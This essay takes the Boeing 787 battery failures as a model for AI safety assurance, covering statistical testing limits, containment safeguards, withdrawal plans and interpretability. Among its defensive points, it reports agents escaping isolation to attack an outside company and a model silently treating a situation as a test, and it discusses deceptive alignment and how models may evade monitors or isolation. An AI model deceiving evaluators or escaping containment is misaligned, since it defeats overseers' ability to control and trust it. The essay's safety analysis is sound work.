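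These inputs are guesses, but reporting only the calculated rate in a safety assessment amounts to assuming there is no chance that the argument behind it is unsound. Giving a range of guesses is more honest, and it shows which assumption most needs checking.

The claim about battery fires had a similar weakness. Even if cells vented only once in 10 million hours, fires would stay within the limit of 1 in a billion hours only if no more than 1 vent in 100 caused a fire. Showing that directly, with 95% confidence, would take 299 vents without a fire. The companies had the single nail test and one accidental vent.

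The same arithmetic applies to Buhl and colleagues' sample objective for an AI safety case, a yearly risk of mass deaths below 1 in 10 million. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the safety case is unsound, and that the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 100 times the objective, no matter how low the safety case's own estimate is.

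### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Direct testing avoids much of this reliance on argument, but it takes too long. A system would have to run without failure for more than 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours (Downer, 2017, *The Aviation Paradox*). By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours would take three times as long. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 342 years without any failures.

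In a 1993 paper, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that the failure rates expected of life-critical software are too low to establish by testing in any practical time. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another paper that year. In their analysis, someone who starts with no useful knowledge of a system's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure.

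In the same model, a system that has run for *T* hours without failure has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of running another *t* hours without failure. Being 99% sure of a 10-hour flight would therefore take 990 hours without failure. Someone who already has good evidence about the system can be more confident than this, but that earlier evidence needs its own justification.

Engineers usually get round the limit with redundancy. As Downer explains, if each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and the system fails only if both do, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million. Testers can check the first figure and calculate the second. But the calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently. If 1% of one part's failures also disable the other, the chance of both failing rises to about 1 in a million.

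Butler and Finelli saw the same difficulty with running several separately written versions of a program. To justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, engineers must show that the versions almost never fail together, and testing for that takes as long as testing the whole system. An AI developer that uses one model to monitor another has the same problem, particularly if it trained both on similar data.

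Even a long test may differ from real use in some way that matters. Downer gives the example of bird-strike tests, in which engineers fire birds into a running jet engine. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, yet experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast. When a claim allows only one failure in a billion hours, even a small mismatch such as this can outweigh the rest of the evidence.

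### How aviation knows its aircraft are reliable

Airliners nevertheless achieve about the reliability that regulators predict for them. Downer's explanation is that regulators mostly judge a new airliner by the service record of earlier ones, after satisfying themselves that the changes will not make it less safe. On this account, the predictions do not really come from tests and calculations, although the official documents present them that way.

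This works because manufacturers change airliners slowly, a practice that Downer calls design stability. Electronic flight controls and new composite materials save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers adopted them only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Because designs stay similar, billions of hours of past flying remain relevant. Investigators also study each accident closely, and manufacturers can apply the findings to the next aircraft because it resembles the last.

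Downer's counterexample is Concorde, which differed from ordinary airliners in shape, speed, materials and cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. One crashed, near Paris in 2000, and Downer considers the crash evidence that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

One crash is weak evidence for such a figure. At 95% confidence, Concorde's record is compatible with a crash rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. The record does support the more modest claim that regulators who approved Concorde could not have known its reliability the way they knew an ordinary jet's.

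It can also be hard to decide in advance what counts as a stable design. Downer treats the move to composite airframes as a modest change because of the earlier military experience, but acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers called it radical. A manufacturer selling a new product has an incentive to describe it as only a small change from earlier ones.

Downer describes the 787's battery as a new technology in an otherwise fairly familiar kind of product, so the long record of safe airliners showed little about it. GS Yuasa tried to use service experience in the usual way, but that experience came from a somewhat different cell in a different application. Boeing later defended the certification by citing the industry's good safety record, which applied less to the failed battery than to the rest of the aircraft.

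### What a clean evaluation of an AI model shows

Suppose a developer gives a general-purpose model 100,000 test prompts, chosen at random from the kind of requests it will receive, and finds no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000. If people send the model a billion requests a day, that rate would mean 30,000 dangerous answers a day.

To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures is at most one a day, the developer would need to test about 3 billion prompts without seeing a failure. It would also need an automatic grader, because people could not read that many answers. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, staff would have 300,000 false alarms to check. If it missed half of the failures, the developer would need twice as many prompts to support the same claim.

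The harm from 30,000 failures depends on the kind of failure. A shopping assistant can give 30,000 slightly wrong answers a day without much harm, while one usable set of instructions for a biological weapon could be a disaster. So developers should calculate a separate limit for each kind of failure instead of reporting one overall rate.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts represent future requests. A developer who collects prompts from ordinary customers learns little about people trying to defeat the safeguards, just as GS Yuasa learned little about aircraft from industrial users.

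### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A test can give more information if it measures how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues use this idea to predict failures too rare to appear in an evaluation.

Because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably look safe if the tester tries it once. Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest of these probabilities increase as the number of prompts grows. They fit a curve to this trend and extend it to the much larger number of requests the model will receive after release.

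An invented example shows how this kind of extrapolation works. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in 100 million attempts, the most dangerous of 1,000 once in 10,000, and the most dangerous of 10,000 once in 100. The number of zeros halves at each step, from eight to four to two. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about once in 10 attempts. The developer can expect failures at that scale even though it may never have seen one.

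Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. This improves on counting failures because it gives warning before the first one occurs. But a forecast from 100,000 prompts would then cover only 100 million, which is a tenth of a day's use at a billion requests a day.

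The method also assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the test prompts and that the trend continues beyond the tested range. Both assumptions can fail when somebody discovers a new way to trick the model and posts it online. The most dangerous prompts would then be of a kind the test did not include, and the fitted curve would not predict them. The forecast is therefore more useful for ordinary requests than for deliberate attacks.

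### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for AI systems based on aviation's numerical limits. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate will cover. Then a developer or outside assessor tests whether the system's failure probability stays below that limit, which doesn't require access to the system's internal numbers.

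The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For an image classifier, RoMA takes a picture that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, such as by adding glare or noise. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if necessary, transforms them to fit one. It uses the curve to calculate the probability that an alteration will cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

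The bell curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates too low to observe directly, but relying on it is also the method's main weakness. A probability of 1 in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the centre of the curve, while the scores from a thousand altered copies will normally reach only a little beyond three. An assessor can therefore check that the scores fit the curve near the middle and still not know whether they fit it at the far end, where the dangerous failures are.

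Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact results on small networks of about 300 artificial neurons. In a test on language models with single characters changed in the input, it was wrong by up to 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare two models that fail about 6% of the time, but the error is more than a million times larger than a failure limit of 1 in a billion. The scores in such tests also often failed the check for a normal distribution, so Levy and Perl say the method cannot give a formal guarantee in those cases.

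The paper's main example is an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians, with a limit of 1 failure in a billion operating hours. It is presented as a proof of concept, with no measured failure rate. According to the paper, a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for the error in an average, to work out in advance how many pictures a test needs. For a margin of 1 in a billion at 99% confidence, the test needs about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> pictures, which would take 73 years on a computer that assessed a billion pictures a second.

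Counting failures would need far fewer trials, about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure at the same confidence level. Hoeffding's inequality is very inefficient for rare events because it allows for the largest possible variation in the results. A practical version of the certificate would need either a much less demanding limit or a better formula.

The procedure samples only pictures that the system classifies correctly, so a certificate based on it alone would not cover pedestrians that the system misses in unaltered pictures. Assessors would have to measure those errors separately. The procedure also measures failures per altered picture, while the limit is per operating hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, many of them nearly identical, so assessors would need separate evidence to convert failures per picture into failures per hour.

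The first stage of the proposal is more convincing than the second. The authority publishes the acceptable failure rate before testing, which makes it harder for a developer to choose a convenient one afterwards. The developer must also repeat the test after any material change to the system. Levy and Perl say explicitly that the certificate does not cover attackers or inputs outside the declared range. The certificate is much better suited to an embedded component that reads a camera than to a general-purpose model, whose users can type anything.

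The main statistical approaches make different assumptions about future use:

| Approach | What it measures | What it assumes about future use |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures in an evaluation | How many test prompts produce a failure | Requests will resemble the test prompts |
| Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts | How the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts | Requests will come from the same mix, and the trend will continue |
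| Levy and Perl's certificate | How often small alterations cause an error | Inputs will stay within the declared range, without deliberate attacks |
| Service experience | Failures in actual use | The system and the way people use it will stay much the same |

### Using service records for AI

An embedded machine-learning component could build up the kind of record Downer describes, because its developers can keep it unchanged. If it never failed in a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate after one year would be one failure in a million hours. Lowering that limit to one in a billion hours would take 1,000 years without a failure, so such a record can support a claim that failures are moderately rare, but not the strictest claim.

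A popular chatbot gathers experience much faster. At a billion requests a day, it handles 3 billion requests in three days, more than any laboratory evaluation is likely to cover. This record becomes less informative each time the developer changes the model, which happens often. It also helps only with failures that society can tolerate while the developer learns from them. After ten years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the probability of one would still be about 26% a year, far too high to test a claim of 1 in 10 million.

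For less severe failures, the developer can decide before release what result would disprove its claim. If it claims one failure per billion requests and receives a billion a day, it should expect about one failure a day. Five or more would occur by chance on about one day in 270, so that many should trigger an investigation. The developer has to check a sample of the answers itself, because users who wanted a dangerous answer are unlikely to report getting one.

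## Accepting safeguards that contain a failure of unknown cause

The 787 returned to passenger service in April 2013, although nobody knew why the two batteries had short-circuited. Boeing tried to make cell failures rarer, but it also assumed that another cell would eventually fail and built an enclosure to protect the aircraft when that happened. This kind of safeguard, called containment, limits the harm from a failure without preventing it. AI developers rely on containment too, because they often cannot explain why a model misbehaves.

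### The return to service

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) required 787 operators to modify the battery system or take other action "before further flight", using a method that the manager of the agency's Seattle certification office had approved. No such method existed yet, so the order grounded every American 787 and stopped deliveries of new ones.

Boeing brought in outside battery experts and narrowed the possible causes of the short circuits to four or five. It sent the FAA a plan on 17 February, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned from the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013), the record of a June hearing. The FAA approved the plan on 12 March, allowed test flights from 25 March and approved the finished modification on 19 April. Ethiopian Airlines resumed service first, on 28 April. By early June,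 all 50 aircraft Boeing had delivered before the grounding were flying again.

On 26 April, 100 days after issuing the grounding order, the FAA replaced it with a new directive. In it, the agency acknowledged that neither the American nor the Japanese investigators had determined the cause (FAA, 2013). It estimated the cost of compliance at about $465,000 per aircraft, nearly all of it for parts. The FAA did not invite public comments before the directive took effect, because the grounding was a heavy economic burden on airlines and a comment period would have prolonged it. The public could comment until 10 June, by which time the whole fleet was back in service.

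### Three layers of protection

The directive required three layers of protection. The first makes cell failures less likely. Because the cause was unknown, Boeing had to address several possible causes at once. It wrapped each cell to isolate it electrically and fitted locking nuts, tightened to a specified torque, so that terminals would not come loose and overheat. It improved how condensation drains from the battery case. The battery now works within a narrower voltage range, which puts less stress on the cells, and has stronger protection against over-discharging. Boeing also changed the manufacturing process and the acceptance tests.

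The second layer makes a failure less likely to spread. Boeing added insulation that blocks heat and electric current between the cells, and between the cells and the case. The electrical insulation matters because current through the grounded case probably helped destroy the Takamatsu battery. Heat-resistant sleeves protect the wiring, and openings in the battery case let hot gas escape so less heat builds up around the remaining cells.

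The third layer is the enclosure, a sealed stainless steel box around the battery case. A titanium duct connects the box to the outside of the aircraft, and a thin metal disc normally seals the duct. If a failing battery raises the pressure enough, the disc bursts and the heat and gas escape through the duct. Boeing designed the box to hold very little oxygen and said this eliminated the possibility of a fire.

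The FAA's special conditions had not required this much protection, according to the NTSB. In Boston, firefighters had repeatedly entered a smoke-filled bay to fight the fire and remove the battery. Because of the enclosure, Boeing now tells firefighters to let a failing battery vent overboard and to stand by in case a fire starts.

### How Boeing tested the redesign

The nail test had produced a milder failure than the ones in service, so Boeing tried to provoke a stronger one. Mike Sinnett of Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that engineers wrapped a heating element around one cell and added about 300 kilojoules of heat. That is about 30% of the electrical energy stored in a fully charged cell, which is about 1,000 kilojoules (75 ampere-hours at 3.7 volts). The heated cell released enough energy to make other cells in the battery vent.

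Boeing then repeated the procedure on an aircraft, with the redesigned battery in its enclosure, the engines running and pilots aboard. The heated cell failed, but the battery kept working for the next hour and the aircraft operated normally throughout. Using a real aircraft also removed a weakness of the 2006 nail test, in which the battery lacked some of its usual electrical connections.

Sinnett called the method "overconservative" because it put more energy into the cell than he expected in any real failure. That is a sensible way to test for an unknown cause, but only one cell failed in the aircraft test he described. The test is therefore good evidence for the insulation but weaker evidence for the enclosure, which in the worst case must contain a battery with all eight cells in runaway.

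The FAA oversaw the testing more closely this time, and its employees witnessed most of the roughly 20 tests. The NTSB later judged that the certification tests, as Boeing described them, were consistent with its recommendation to force a cell into runaway.

### The venting at Narita

On 14 January 2014, a maintenance technician in the cockpit of a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Narita saw white smoke rising from under the fuselage. The airline had received the aircraft seven months earlier with the redesigned battery installed. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that one of the main battery's eight cells, number 5, had overheated and vented. The battery had dropped to 27 volts, about what would be expected from the loss of one cell.

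Electrolyte had spilled inside the enclosure and left a brownish residue around the vent on the outside of the aircraft, but the electronics bay was clean and undamaged. The bureau concluded that the protections against the failure spreading and against harm to the aircraft had worked as intended. It also thought the battery could have supplied enough voltage for the aircraft to keep flying if the failure had happened in flight.

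The inspection suggests that the insulation had less margin than this conclusion implies. In cell 6, next to the failed cell, part of a separator had shrunk and discoloured from the heat. The cell still worked, but Boeing's original safety assessment had listed such shrinkage as a possible cause of an internal short circuit. A single event also cannot show that the new insulation kept the runaway from spreading, because runaway stayed within one cell when the NTSB drove a nail into a cool battery of the old design.

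The evidence on whether the redesign made venting rarer is also thin. The fleet flew about 52,000 hours with the old battery and about 198,000 with the new one before the Narita event. If both designs vented equally often, at least two of the three events would fall within the first 52,000 hours about 11% of the time. The record therefore favours the new design but does not establish that it vented less often.

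The bureau believed that an internal short circuit had overheated cell 5 but could not find the cause of the short circuit. Investigators took apart four of the other cells and found wrinkled foils, tiny metal particles and one small deposit that might have been metallic lithium. They could not show that any of these would cause a short circuit, and taking the cells apart might have produced some of the particles.

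The bureau asked Boeing to speed up further design improvements, partly for passengers' "peace of mind". FlightGlobal reported that the request went further than the American and Japanese accident investigators had. Boeing replied that it was still confident in the improvements it had already made and would keep working on reliability.

### The case for flying again

Margaret Gilligan, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, argued at the hearing that regulators can make an aircraft safe without knowing exactly what went wrong. Her main precedent was TWA Flight 800, which crashed in 1996 after its centre fuel tank exploded. Investigators never found what made the spark. The remedy was to fill the space above the fuel with gas that does not support burning, so a spark from any source would be harmless.

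This is a good precedent for the enclosure, which also works regardless of what starts the failure. Gilligan's other example, the Boeing 737 rudder malfunctions that caused two fatal accidents in the 1990s, is less similar. The remedy combined design changes with new procedures and training, and a pilot's response to a malfunction may depend on recognising it.

The length of the investigation also supports the decision. The NTSB did not finish until November 2014, 19 months after the aircraft returned to service, and it still could not explain the short circuit. If the FAA had insisted on knowing the cause, the grounding would have had no foreseeable end. Fixing one suspected cause would not obviously have been safer either, since the companies had already modified the battery twice during development to address a suspected trigger.

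### The case against

Only the FAA and Boeing testified at the hearing, so the criticism there came from members of the subcommittee. Rick Larsen, its senior Democrat, suggested that the special conditions had set a bad test. Gilligan answered that the FAA had seen no data showing that its standard was bad. Larsen also quoted a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that FAA staff were struggling to keep up with changes in the industry.

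The original installation did not contain the January failures, although nobody on board was seriously hurt. The FAA justified its directive by citing the release of flammable electrolyte, heat damage and smoke on both aircraft. Seven weeks later, Gilligan said that the system had "contained the event within the battery" during the in-flight failure. Gilligan and Sinnett both presented the January failures as proof that aviation's layered approach to safety had worked. Calling the outcome a success makes it harder to see why the enclosure was necessary.

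Walter Shawlee, an electronics designer, argued in an Aviation Today column that the underlying problem remained because Boeing had kept the same battery chemistry, and that the heavy enclosure had used up the weight saving that justified lithium-ion batteries. He also warned that the tests of the new design might miss failures because they were badly conceived, as the earlier tests had. He wanted Boeing to publish the condition of every battery it removed during the refit, which would have shown whether other batteries were deteriorating.

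The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) wanted the search for a cause to continue despite containment. In September 2014, it asked the FAA to make Boeing keep studying how the short circuits began, including the effects of low temperature and manufacturing variations (JTSB, 2014). It also asked the FAA to review whether the type certificate dealt adequately with the risk of heat spreading between cells.

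These criticisms limit what the enclosure can justify, though they do not show that the aircraft should have stayed on the ground. The enclosure can make a cell failure survivable, but the operator still loses a battery, and every failure tests the barrier again.

### When containment can replace a known cause

The rate of uncontained failures is the rate at which cells vent multiplied by the chance that the barrier fails to contain a vent. Since nobody knew why the cells vented, engineers could not calculate the venting rate from the design. The record after the redesign suggests about one vent per 200,000 flight hours. At that rate, uncontained failures would stay below the limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, only if the barrier failed in fewer than one in 5,000 vents.

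Showing this by testing alone would take about 15,000 vents without a barrier failure. That figure is strict, because neither of the 2013 failures destroyed an aircraft, though both were uncontained. But it explains why a steel box is appealing. Engineers know how steel behaves under heat and pressure, so they can build in a large margin instead of testing thousands of batteries. Containment is useful when engineers understand the barrier much better than what it contains.

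An engineer can choose that margin only if the worst case has a limit. A battery has one because it holds a fixed amount of material and energy. Boeing's original analysis set the limit too low, at one vented cell. The enclosure is meant to cope with the whole battery.

The barrier must also not depend on the part that fails. Boeing originally expected the aircraft's ventilation system to deal with smoke from a battery, but in Boston the battery failure cut that system's power. The disc in the new enclosure needs no electricity because pressure from the failing battery opens it. It does depend on maintenance, so the FAA made replacing the disc and certain other parts of the enclosure a condition of continued airworthiness.

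A barrier also needs to be tested against the full failure, because its designers may have misjudged the loads that the failure will put on it. For the enclosure, that means a test with all eight cells in thermal runaway, starting from a hot battery in its normal installation. The heater test and the Narita event involved only single-cell failures, so they cannot replace such a test.

A system must also be able to tolerate losing the contained part. The FAA did not consider the 787's batteries critical in flight, because they were needed only if some of the aircraft's six generators failed. But two of those generators run off the auxiliary power unit, which needs its own battery to start. The JTSB also found that a switch inside the battery very likely opened unexpectedly when cells vented. The aircraft could then lose the whole battery instead of one cell, so the board asked the FAA to reassess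 the risk of losing all electrical power.

Finally, someone has to report and investigate every failure, including those that the barrier contains. The battery failure at Narita did not count as a serious incident under Japanese rules, but eight organisations, including Boeing, both airlines and the FAA, helped the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau examine it. Their work produced the best evidence of how the redesign performed in service. The NTSB wanted future batteries to monitor the temperature and voltage of each cell and record any readings outside limits. In its tests, a small drop in voltage came about 0.8 seconds before a cell vented. That is too little warning for a pilot to act on, but a recording of the drop could help investigators find the cause.

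### Applying the conditions to AI safeguards

Four common AI safeguards contain failures in a similar way. A misuse filter checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Restricted access limits a model to approved users. Monitoring lets people or software watch what a model does and stop it. An isolated test environment lets a developer run a model on computers cut off from outside networks before trusting it.

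| Safeguard | What it limits | Hidden dependence to look for | Test against the full failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | Which requests get an answer | The filter and the model misjudge the same requests | Put the filter in front of a model that never refuses |
| Restricted access | Who can use the model | An approved user's account falls into other hands | Assume one approved user is malicious and measure the possible harm |
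| Monitoring | How long harmful behaviour continues | The monitor relies on the model's own account of its actions | Stage harmful actions and time the response |
| Isolated test environment | What the model can reach | The model can change the settings that isolate it | Have specialists check every connection, assuming the model is hostile |

#### Limiting the worst case

Most general-purpose models don't meet the condition that the worst case be limited. A battery's materials limit the harm it can do, but the harm from a model's dangerous answer depends on what somebody does with it. A filter reduces the number of such answers but doesn't limit the damage from one that gets through. Restricting access is better in this respect, because a developer with 200 approved customers can at least consider what each of them could do.

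Monitoring limits the harm only if someone can respond in time. If a model takes one action a second and a person needs ten minutes to respond to an alert, the model will take 600 actions before the person responds. The developer needs a control that holds actions nobody can undo, such as sending a file to a stranger, until someone approves them.

Isolation can set a firm limit if it works. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in a July attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. Developers who describe an environment as isolated should therefore test whether it is, and ask what the model could do if it is not.

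An embedded machine-learning component is easier to contain. Suppose a runway detector can only send a position to the autopilot, and a conventional program rejects any position that disagrees with the aircraft's other instruments. At worst, either the program rejects the position and the pilots land without the detector, or the position is wrong but close enough to pass the check. Engineers can calculate the maximum size of an error that passes the check without knowing its cause.

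#### Keeping the barrier independent

A filter or monitor that is itself a trained model may miss the same dangerous request that the main model fails to refuse. Ordinary permissions are less likely to fail together with the main model. If a payment system rejects any transfer over $100, the limit holds however the model reasons, provided the model cannot change it.

Model improvements can also make an unchanged barrier less effective. A replacement battery with the same chemistry and capacity puts about the same load on its enclosure, but a new model with stronger computer skills may be much better able to get past the software that isolates it. The developer therefore needs to repeat the test even if that software is identical.

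#### Testing the barrier without the model's help

Many safety tests measure the model and its safeguards together. If a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests and only one reaches the filter, the developer learns little about the filter. Boeing had a similar problem testing its safeguards until it found a way to make cells fail violently. A developer can do the equivalent by testing the filter, in a secure setting, with a version of the model that has no tendency to refuse, and counting how many dangerous requests get through. That count shows how much protection would remain if the model stopped refusing for an unknown reason.

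The developer should also test whether it can stop the model. An emergency shutdown that nobody has practised might take hours because the right employee is asleep, or might leave some copies running on a customer's computers.

#### Tolerating the loss and reporting the event

When a filter blocks a request, the user gets no answer. Each loss is usually minor, but if a service receives a billion harmless requests a day and its filter blocks one in 1,000, a million go unanswered every day. Users will then press the developer to loosen the filter. A weaker model that answers the blocked requests can relieve some of that pressure, as the 787's generators make the loss of a battery tolerable.

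A shutdown is harder to tolerate once customers depend on the model. If a hospital uses the model to sort urgent cases, it needs another way to sort them before the developer can safely switch the model off. The developer should therefore find out which customers have no alternative, and either help them arrange one or advise them against relying on the model.

Contained AI failures are also easy to overlook. The Narita battery sent smoke out of the aircraft, but a dangerous answer blocked by a filter harms no one and leaves no visible sign. Developers should record these events and investigate a sample of them, because a sudden rise could mean the model has become more likely to give dangerous answers. Reporting rules that cover only actual harm would exclude these events.

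### One model with two sets of safeguards

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that Anthropic released on 9 November, both built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Fable and Mythos differ in their containment, so Anthropic cannot defend Fable by arguing that its model lacks the abilities available to Mythos users. Each product needs its own safety argument. Fable's depends mainly on how well the safeguards recognise dangerous requests from a very large number of unknown users, while Mythos's depends more on how carefully Anthropic chooses the organisations that use it and how well they protect their access.

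Security researchers whose legitimate work Fable blocks can apply for Mythos, which makes Fable's restrictions easier to tolerate and gives Anthropic less reason to loosen them for everyone. But both products share any flaw in the underlying model, so if Anthropic finds one through Mythos, it has to check Fable too.

### Deciding to withdraw a system

Containment can fail, so a safety argument should also explain how to take the system out of use. The FAA grounded the 787 just over a day after the Takamatsu landing. Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways had already stopped flying their 787s voluntarily, and authorities in Japan, Europe, India and elsewhere soon ordered their operators to do the same.

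The FAA grounded the 787 before it knew the cause of the failures and before anyone had died. Gilligan gave three reasons: the agency had little service experience with the aircraft, the failures had come close together, and one had happened in flight. She explained that the FAA could have used a long service record to judge how serious the failures were, but with a new aircraft it had to stop the flying first. In a statement that day, published in International Airport Review's *FAA statement* (2013), the agency said operators must demonstrate that the batteries were safe before flying again, which put the burden of proof on the operators.

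An AI model is easier to withdraw if its developer hosts it than if the developer publishes its weights, the internal numbers needed to run it. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. Anyone can download published weights and run the model themselves.

| | The 787 | Hosted AI model | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop its use | Aviation authorities, each for its own operators | The developer, and sometimes a government | Nobody can stop every copy |
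| How fast | About a day after the second failure | Hours or days | Developers can stop offering downloads, but existing copies remain |
| What ends the stop | A modification that the regulator approves | Usually the developer's own decision | Not applicable |

Hosted models are in one way easier to withdraw than aircraft, because a developer can restore an earlier version for all users from one place. The battery modification took about 112 hours of work on each 787. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. A rollback works only if the earlier version is still available and safe enough, so developers should keep such a version ready.

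The weaker point is who can order the withdrawal. OpenAI decided to withdraw its own product. The US government can act too, as it did against Anthropic's models in June 2026. But without public safety rules like the ones Boeing had to meet, a developer may not know what evidence it needs to get such an order lifted, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the government lifted it for good reasons.

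Publishing a model's weights removes most containment and makes recall impossible. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the developer's filter, and the developer cannot monitor its use or restrict access to it. The safety argument therefore has to hold without these safeguards from the first day. If the developer cannot make that argument, it can still offer the model as a hosted service and publish the weights later.

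A developer can also pause before a model is in use. Dario Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and is continuing smaller-scale research. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay.

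Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The release pause most resembles the 787 grounding because it ends when a safeguard improves rather than on a set date. But it applies only to future releases, and Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters are good enough.

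The training delay may have little effect on the wider danger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix specific weaknesses. The company could show that it did so by publishing what it planned to improve and how it tested the result.

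A developer can settle much of this before releasing a model. A withdrawal plan should name the people who can order a stop, including someone outside the team that wants to keep the model running, and set a deadline for completing it. It should list events that trigger a stop even if nobody has been hurt or the cause is unknown. The plan should also include a test for returning the model to service, such as showing that a new filter works when the model fails to refuse a request. An outside reviewer should judge the result.

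## Where the comparison between batteries and AI models fails

An AI model resembles the 787's battery in that its makers cannot fully explain why it fails, but the two differ in most other respects. Some of these differences make the battery's lessons less useful to an AI developer, and others make them more urgent.

### A hazard that Boeing already knew about

Boeing and the FAA knew about thermal runaway. The FAA had described the danger in its 2006 issue paper, and Boeing's safety assessment listed internal short circuits among the causes of venting. The 787 case therefore shows how experienced organisations can dismiss a hazard they have already identified, but it is weak evidence about hazards that nobody has foreseen.

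Other aviation accidents are better examples of previously unknown failure modes than the 787 battery failures. McCormick and colleagues describe an airliner that lost thrust in both engines after they took in hail. Until then, engineers had not known that ice and water needed separate treatment in engine certification. Investigators learned that water in fuel causes serious problems within a certain temperature range only after another aircraft landed short of a runway.

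A traceability record would not have prevented either event, because nobody could have filled in the column for the hazard.

The 787 failures are a good reason to check known assumptions, but they give little reason to think that checking them will catch a new kind of failure. For that, a developer needs safeguards that work whatever goes wrong, and needs to choose the first uses cautiously. McCormick and colleagues suggest trying new technology where failures do little harm, such as a pilotless crop sprayer over a field kept clear of people.

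Several of the AI failures that worry researchers are closer to the 787's battery hazard, because they are already known. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2019 on "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves perfectly during training and evaluation but very differently in use. Researchers had named this problem years before they could measure related behaviour in leading models. A developer who dismissed it after one reassuring test would repeat Boeing's mistake. Nobody knows how many of a future model's failures have already been identified.

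### Physics, and what researchers can read inside a model

McCormick and colleagues argue that the 787's battery problems are "grounded in physics", so engineers can presumably investigate and understand them and find remedies that demonstrably work. About AI, however, they write that "we simply have no basis for making any meaningful predictions".

Investigators understood the physics of the battery and ran months of laboratory tests, but they never found what started the short circuits. The physics did let Boeing design the enclosure around known limits, such as how much energy a cell can hold. Nobody has comparable figures for a general-purpose AI model, such as the most deception that a model of a given size can contain.

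The comparison is also too harsh on AI, at least by now. Developers can forecast some rare failures from a model's most dangerous test prompts, and interpretability researchers can read a little of what happens inside the model. They study its activations, the long list of numbers that makes up its internal state while it works, and try to find out what these numbers represent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a recent tool of this kind from Anthropic. The tool starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of activations into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The researchers train both copies together until the reconstruction is good, so the text has to carry information about the activations. Before Anthropic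 released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool exposed cases in which the model's activations represented a situation as a test, although its written output never mentioned one.

An accident investigator would want to calibrate such an instrument before trusting it. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward explanations for being true or even readable, so a fluent explanation may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

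Researchers disagree about how far interpretability research can go. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and tracing the causes of misbehaviour. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original aim on the grounds that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of the circuits inside models.

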